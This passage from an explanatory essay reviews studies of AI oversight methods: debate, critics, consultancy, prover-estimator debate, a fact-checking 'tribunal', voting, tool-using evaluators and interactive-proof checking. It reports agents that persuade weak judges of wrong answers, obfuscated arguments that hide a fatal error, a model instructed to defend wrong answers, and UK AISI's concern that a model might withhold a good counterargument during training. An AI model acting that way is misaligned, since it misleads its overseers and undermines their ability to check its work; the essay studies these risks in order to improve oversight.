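Three months before the May paper, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results. In one format, two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a solution to a programming task and defended it against the other. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, judged the solutions and could accept both, one or neither. It accepted 90% of the wrong solutions. It accepted 39% when the two copies defended their solutions without responding to each other, and 30% when it saw only the solutions.

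Debate lowered the judge's accuracy mostly when both solutions were wrong. In those cases, the judge reached the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after separate defences. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right.

Neither debater had a reason to say that both solutions had failed. The researchers later dropped the format because models judged only on the quality of their own answers had no incentive to engage with each other. When a critic reviews a single solution, the judge has a simpler question to answer, and every objection counts towards rejecting that solution. The critic's job may also be easier to learn, since models in the debate-training experiments were much worse at convincing a judge of the true solution than at pointing out mistakes in a false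 one.

Stronger judges seem to explain much of the later success, so the change of format probably isn't the whole explanation. In February, the team also tried a single solution with a critic, which beat consultancy in only one of eight comparisons. The judges in those experiments were GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-4B didn't benefit in May either.

The answer key may also have been wrong. The tasks came from BigCodeBench, and a later review found problems in 646 of its 1,140 original tasks. One task asked for a series covering January 1 to January 10 inclusive, but the test expected nine entries. A judge that accepted a program producing ten would have been right, but the test would have marked the program wrong. Elasky and colleagues now blame such faults for the 90% figure. However, the team had already repaired some of the tasks before the February experiment, and faulty tests affect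 every format to some degree. Only a rerun on the fully repaired tasks could show how much of the gap remains.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

A critic can point out an error, such as a double charge, only if it can find it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem that appeared when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The opponent might know that the conclusion was false and still be unable to say which step was wrong.

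In the prime-counting game, for instance, an opponent who could not count the primes would have to guess at every step which half was false. Similarly, a model might defend the payment code with two hundred claims, one of which is false. If the critic has time to examine only ten and has no clue where to look, it has a 5% chance of finding the false one.

Requiring the author to spell out every step in a form that a person can check would solve this in principle, and the 2023 protocol for doubly-efficient debate does so. For a large code change, the author would have to document why every part works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full argument can be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the argument the system itself relies on is short.

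Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose different rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one probability and indicate whether it is too high or too low. The two models repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge.

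Under these rules, the estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If the prover's case is obfuscated, the estimator can give its claims low probabilities, and the prover loses unless it can show that one of those probabilities is unreasonable. This works like the burden of proof in Shin's model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover.

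An honest prover also needs to assume stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose a case for the payment code has a hundred independent steps, all of which must hold. The whole case is about 90% likely if each step is 99.9% likely, but only about 37% likely if each step is 99% likely. Nobody can estimate probabilities that finely, so the protocol rejects such a case even when it is correct. A large set of overlapping tests is more stable because doubts about any single test make little difference.

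Without stability, then, the protocol raises false alarms but does not accept false arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, and the prover needs only one stable argument. But nobody knows how many correct answers to difficult questions have one. An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and three of its authors found and corrected it.

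These results prove how ideal players would behave, but training may not produce such players. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a model might avoid using a good counterargument in training so that training never reinforces it. The institute says it doesn't yet know how to rule this out. The human judgements at the end of each debate also have to be reliable enough.

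Elasky's critics had an easier task, since a contest program is short enough to work through by hand, and they still agreed with 22% to 53% of the wrong answers. A critic may be even less likely to find the fault in a 4,000-line change, so the estimator's rule is useful even without the rest of the protocol. If the critic finds nothing but the author can't provide convincing tests of the retry function, the judge should not accept the change.

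## Opposing roles against a single evaluator with the same budget

Adding a critic also adds computation. A company that has the budget for five readings of the payment code could divide them among a critic, a defender and a judge. It could also have one evaluator read the code five times and take a majority vote, pay for a larger model, or give the evaluator tools to run the retry function. Opposing roles are worth having only if they beat these alternatives at about the same cost.

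### Debate against a judge that answers alone

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison from Google DeepMind, tested AI judges on nine sets of questions with two possible answers. In three sets, the debaters could read a source article and the judge could not. In the other six, which included maths, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters, and the judges ranged from the same model down to the much smaller Gemma 7B.

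Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task. It clearly beat a judge answering alone only when that judge lacked the article, and even then the weakest judge did not benefit. Judges given the article and no debaters were the most accurate of all. On the text questions where judge and debaters had the same information, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did worse, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

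The debates also used far more computation than the lone judge, who answered once. Two debaters gave three speeches each and drafted every speech four times, for 24 drafts per debate. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges' training had prepared them better for answering questions than for judging debates, so judges with practice might do better at judging them.

They also let the consultant choose its own answer. On the questions with an article, it chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with this open consultancy than with a debate in which one side chose its answer. But when the first model had picked the wrong answer, judges rejected it much more often after a debate than after open consultancy, though they also rejected more right answers.

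### Three hundred claims in sealed packets

The closest thing to a fair test is *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026), in which AI models checked 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. Each claim came with a packet, usually of eight passages, that mixed the fact-checkers' evidence with passages about other claims. Every method used the same packets, with no further searching. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information.

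The single evaluator was Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model with about nine billion parameters, which read the packet once. For the vote, the same model read the packet five times, with the passages in a different order each time. The third method, called a Tribunal, splits the work into roles. An advocate quotes passages and states whether they support or refute the claim. A challenger, who doesn't see the advocate's work, quotes counter-evidence and missing qualifications. A program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then reads them without knowing who proposed them or what they are meant to show.

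The program admits a finding only if the auditor's reading agrees with the proposer's. If all the admitted findings point the same way, that becomes the verdict. If none are admitted, the tribunal abstains. The researchers tried the tribunal alone, counting an abstention as "not enough information". They also tried using it to correct the single judge, replacing the judge's verdict whenever the tribunal reached its own.

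| Method | Right, out of 300 | Tokens (word fragments) per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, 9B model | 186 | 3,754 |
| Vote of five readings, 9B model | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone, 9B in every role | 164 | 17,244 |
| 9B judge corrected by that tribunal | 195 | about 21,000 |
| One reading, 27B model | 156 | 3,824 |
| Tribunal alone, 27B in every role | 156 | 16,709 |
| 27B judge corrected by that tribunal | 176 | about 20,500 |

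Voting and correction each raised the 9B judge's accuracy by about three percentage points, on similar budgets. The tribunal alone did worse than a single reading on about a fifth of the budget. With other combinations of models in its roles, the tribunal was right on 153 to 164 of the 300 claims. Correction by one combination raised the 9B judge's score to 197, the highest in the study, but a sample of 300 is too small to distinguish 197 from 196.

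Neither method gained much, probably because readings by the same model share most of their mistakes. If the five readings had been independent and each right 62% of the time, at least three of them would have been right about 72% of the time. The actual vote was right 65% of the time, and all five readings agreed on 200 of the 300 claims.

### Why the tribunal abstained so often

When the 9B tribunal reached a verdict, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the single judge's definite verdicts. But it abstained on 132 claims, and the judge had been right about 63 of those. When the tribunal was used to correct the judge, its abstentions left the judge's verdicts in place. It fixed 16 of the judge's mistakes and replaced 7 correct verdicts with wrong ones.

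Most abstentions happened because the auditor thought the quotations neither supported nor refuted the claim. In other cases the program's rules were too strict. For example, one claim was that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the packet contained three figures between 8.2% and 10.9%. Three of the single judges called the claim refuted. In the 27B tribunal, the advocate, the challenger and the auditor all agreed, but a rule required any comparison of numbers to cover a period stated in the claim, and the claim stated none. All six versions of the tribunal abstained.

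The sample also put the tribunal at a disadvantage. It contained 45 claims with conflicting evidence, a larger share than in the original dataset, and the tribunal almost never returned that verdict. This explains a small part of the gap, since the single judge got only seven of those claims right. The corrected judge could still return all four verdicts, so its tie with the vote is the better comparison.

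### The auditor mattered and the advocates did not

Pavlíček and colleagues also varied which model played which role. Changing the size of the models that proposed evidence affected whether the tribunal was right on 8% to 10% of claims, about as many as shuffling the passages did for the single judge. Changing the size of the auditor affected 19% to 20%. One tribunal's challenger was the weakest model in the study, which got only 99 claims right by itself. That tribunal still reached the same outcome as another tribunal with the same auditor in 95% of hearings.

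The design explains this, because the advocate and challenger could only point to quotations in a short packet that everyone had, and the auditor never heard them argue. The auditor was in effect a second judge, reading the evidence without knowing what each quotation was meant to show. With the same 9B proposers, a 9B auditor admitted 106 supporting findings and a 27B auditor admitted 68.

The 27B model was just as strict when it judged alone. One claim named two men who had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet included the attack and the sentence but not the names. The 9B judge accepted the claim. The 27B judge followed its instructions literally and answered "not enough information", which lost it a point because the fact-checkers had marked the claim as supported.

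This was the main reason paying for a larger model failed here. The researchers developed their instructions with the 9B model and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so other setups could well favour the larger one. They cite a 2026 study of multiple-choice questions in which one call to a 70B model beat every arrangement of a related 8B model, including debate.

An auditor from another developer also made largely the same mistakes. The 27B Qwen judge and a judge from Google's Gemma family were both wrong on 124 claims, and on 115 of those they gave the same wrong verdict. The most useful tribunal paired the strict 27B judge with the more lenient 9B auditor. It raised the judge's score by ten points, but only to 186, which the 9B model had reached in a single reading. The researchers did not try a vote of five with the 27B model, so it is unclear whether repetition would have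 helped it as much.

The tribunal's advocate could also quote evidence against the claim, and no model was rewarded for winning. The study is therefore better evidence about splitting a job into roles than about a contest between opponents.

### Nothing to search for

Human opponents did best when they could search for evidence. Losing advocates searched harder than neutral investigators, and opponents beat a neutral judge when they had a clue to follow up. The challenger in the fact-checking study had only eight fixed passages, so it could not search and had no clue of its own. The study therefore did not test whether a model with a reason to refute a claim would search longer, find a better source or think of a test that a neutral evaluator would skip.

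The same team had earlier tested a version with search, using a 9B model and an archive of stored web pages. On two sets of a hundred claims, the tribunal was right on 47 and 36, compared with 50 and 39 for the single judge, and it made about twelve to thirteen times as many calls. Using the tribunal to correct the judge on the second set raised the judge's score from 39 to 42, which may be chance. Even with search, the tribunal didn't beat the single judge, but about one hearing in ten failed to finish, and the models again had no stake in the result. Letting the single judge search once more also changed nothing.

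The researchers also ran a test in which they removed the fact-checkers' evidence and left only passages about other claims. The safest response was usually not to decide. The 9B judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims and the 9B tribunal decided 38, a difference that could be due to chance. One of those claims was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The advocate and challenger both quoted a passage from an unrelated story about a prank website called React 365. The auditor accepted it, and the tribunal ruled the claim refuted. Checking that a quotation is genuine helped the judges of the story debates, but it does not show that the quotation is relevant.

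### A judge with weaknesses to exploit

Opponents look more useful when the agent they oppose knows how to fool the judge. In August 2026, researchers rebuilt the image experiment from the 2018 debate proposal and added comparisons. The judge was a small image classifier that saw four of the 36 squares in a picture. An agent that saw the whole picture named what it showed and picked squares to persuade the judge. Under consultancy, the agent picked all four squares, while under debate it picked two and an opponent picked the other two to make the judge doubt the answer.

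The agent's only goal was to persuade, so it would name the wrong object if the squares could make that answer more convincing. The researchers measured how often its answer was right as they varied its strength, from picking squares at random to finding the best possible combination. Under consultancy, accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of pictures as the agent grew stronger, because it found unusual combinations that fooled the judge. Under debate, final accuracy ranged from 4 points below its starting level to 2 points above. With the strongest agents, debate was 5 to 23 points more accurate than consultancy.

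But the baseline was already good. With random squares, the agent does best by naming the object that the judge would choose if it averaged its predictions over all 58,905 combinations of four squares. This ensemble needs neither an agent that selects evidence nor an opponent. Debate beat it by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets.

The opponent stopped helping once the researchers trained the judge on the squares that agents showed it. Every method then got the same number of judge evaluations. When the judge could also see the agent's answer, consultancy and the best version of debate both reached about 94% on handwritten digits. In this experiment, the opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping the agent from exploiting the judge's weaknesses, which averaging or training did about as well.

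Averaging works on digits because a few random squares usually give some evidence of which digit is shown. Three random lines from a novel would rarely answer a question about its plot, and thirty random lines from 4,000 would rarely reveal the double charge. The result therefore carries over best to cases where an evaluator can learn something from every part of the work. An opponent also does not fully protect human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks shifted people's verdicts towards the side that used them.

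### Copies that talk and copies that vote

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a looser method, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Experiments with this method show whether exchanging arguments works better than making the same number of separate attempts. They can't show what an assigned opponent adds, because no copy has to defend a side.

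Opposing roles usually don't outperform a single evaluator with the same budget. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models, with three agents answering over three rounds. The three agents beat a single answer, but not a vote among nine independent answers by the same model. In mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat. Similarly, the first message from Elasky's critics produced most of their benefit.

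In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), models that revised their answers alone matched or beat models that discussed their answers, on a set of hard exam questions. One 7B model scored 66.7% alone and 60.7% in discussion. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found a slight average advantage for discussion over voting, with many wins and losses that cancelled out. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, *Debate or Vote* (2025) shows that a vote over the first answers accounts for most of the gain that people credit to discussion.

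One exception is *MADIAVE* (2025), which used GPT-4o to infer product details that a listing implies but does not state. With ten calls for each method, two agents talking for five rounds were right 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a vote. But five agents talking for two rounds, also ten calls, scored only 86.2%. The advantage depended on how the ten calls were arranged, so it is hard to count on for a new task.

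*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports much larger gains, but without an equal budget. Three models solved puzzles about characters who always lie, always tell the truth, or do either. On puzzles with four characters, the majority answer was completely right 17% of the time before discussion and 69% after. But the models discussed one character at a time and reconsidered after each discussion, which takes at least 24 further calls for these puzzles. A stronger model could also break ties. A vote among thirty independent answers might have closed some or most of the gap.

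Wu and colleagues show that discussion can fail because of pressure from the majority. When most of the team was wrong, the strongest model they analysed corrected itself about a third of the time, and a weak one only 3.6% of the time. A vote among independent copies avoids this pressure because no copy sees the others' answers.

### Giving the evaluator tools

The single evaluator has so far only read, but it can also run things, and the best evidence for this comes from software. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews an experiment in which an AI evaluator checked the work of coding agents on 55 realistic tasks. The evaluator could use tools and follow each step, for instance by checking whether the code compiled. In one comparison, its decisions differed from the majority of human reviewers 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for an ordinary AI judge that saw only the final output.

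The gap is very large, and the evaluator needed no opponent. But the evaluator both had tools and saw more of the work, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Agreement with human reviewers is also not quite the same as being right. The objection to a neutral AI magistrate applies here too, because an evaluator with tools must still aim for the right answer.

Yu also describes panels with opposing roles, including one with a grader, a prosecutor and a defender, that agreed with human ratings better than earlier methods did. Another panel improved on a single prompt by roughly 10 to 16%, but by less when every member had the same role. A panel uses much more compute than a single prompt, so these results don't show whether repeated prompts would have done as well.

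For the payment code, a company should probably spend money on letting the evaluator run tests before it spends any on an argument about the code. An evaluator that can drop the connection at different moments and count the charges can find the fault without a critic. A critic with the same tool may still be useful if it tries dropping the connection and the evaluator doesn't.

### One model's answer, checked step by step

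A person can also question a single model without having to trust its explanations, using a protocol that Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) describe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. The organiser then picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it only after enough checks have passed.

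The organiser picks at random from a complete list, so a clever answer can't steer the check away from a conflict. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does so. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), and all n checks with probability at most (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ. A true claim can also fail if the model gives an inadequate answer or the person makes a mistake. If a is the lowest chance of an adequate answer, a true claim passes all n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. More checks therefore reduce the risk of accepting a false claim but increase the risk of rejecting a true one.

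Zhang and colleagues illustrate the advantage with matrix multiplication. Multiplying two matrices in full would expose any error in a claimed product, but a person may make mistakes in such a long calculation. A shorter check multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. With the error rates they assume, five short checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, which meets their 5% target, compared with 6.2% for the full calculation. The full calculation also meets the target if they assume it is half as demanding.

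The schedule shows how quickly the method becomes impractical. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, a random check lands on the conflict 1% of the time. If the organiser gets 90% of checks right, the schedule must pass 332 checks before the risk of accepting a bad one falls below 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss the conflict only 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes were independent. Over 332 checks, the guaranteed chance that a sound schedule will pass is practically zero.

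No person has tried the protocol yet. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with AI models in both roles, though the questioning model chose its own challenges instead of following the random procedure. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted 101 of Sonnet's 151 correct first answers without a change, and only 7 of the 47 wrong ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, it fooled Haiku in 12 of 198 attempts, or in 18 when they also told it that Haiku was a smaller model. Questioning didn't help on a harder exam, where Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and 25% of the right ones. Like the weak judges that copied their critics, it probably couldn't check the answers it was given.

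The guarantee would not cover the payment code as a whole, because nobody can list everything a program might do on every possible input. If a person has to interpret the company's contract with the bank each time, the company could apply the protocol to a narrower claim, such as that the program handles each of 200 documented payment failures as the contract requires. Zhang and colleagues propose testing such reviews on people by giving three groups the same total time. One group would make a single overall check, the second would check evidence supplied in advance step by step, and the third would check evidence supplied on request step by step. A fourth group that spent the same time hearing an opponent would allow a comparison with debate.
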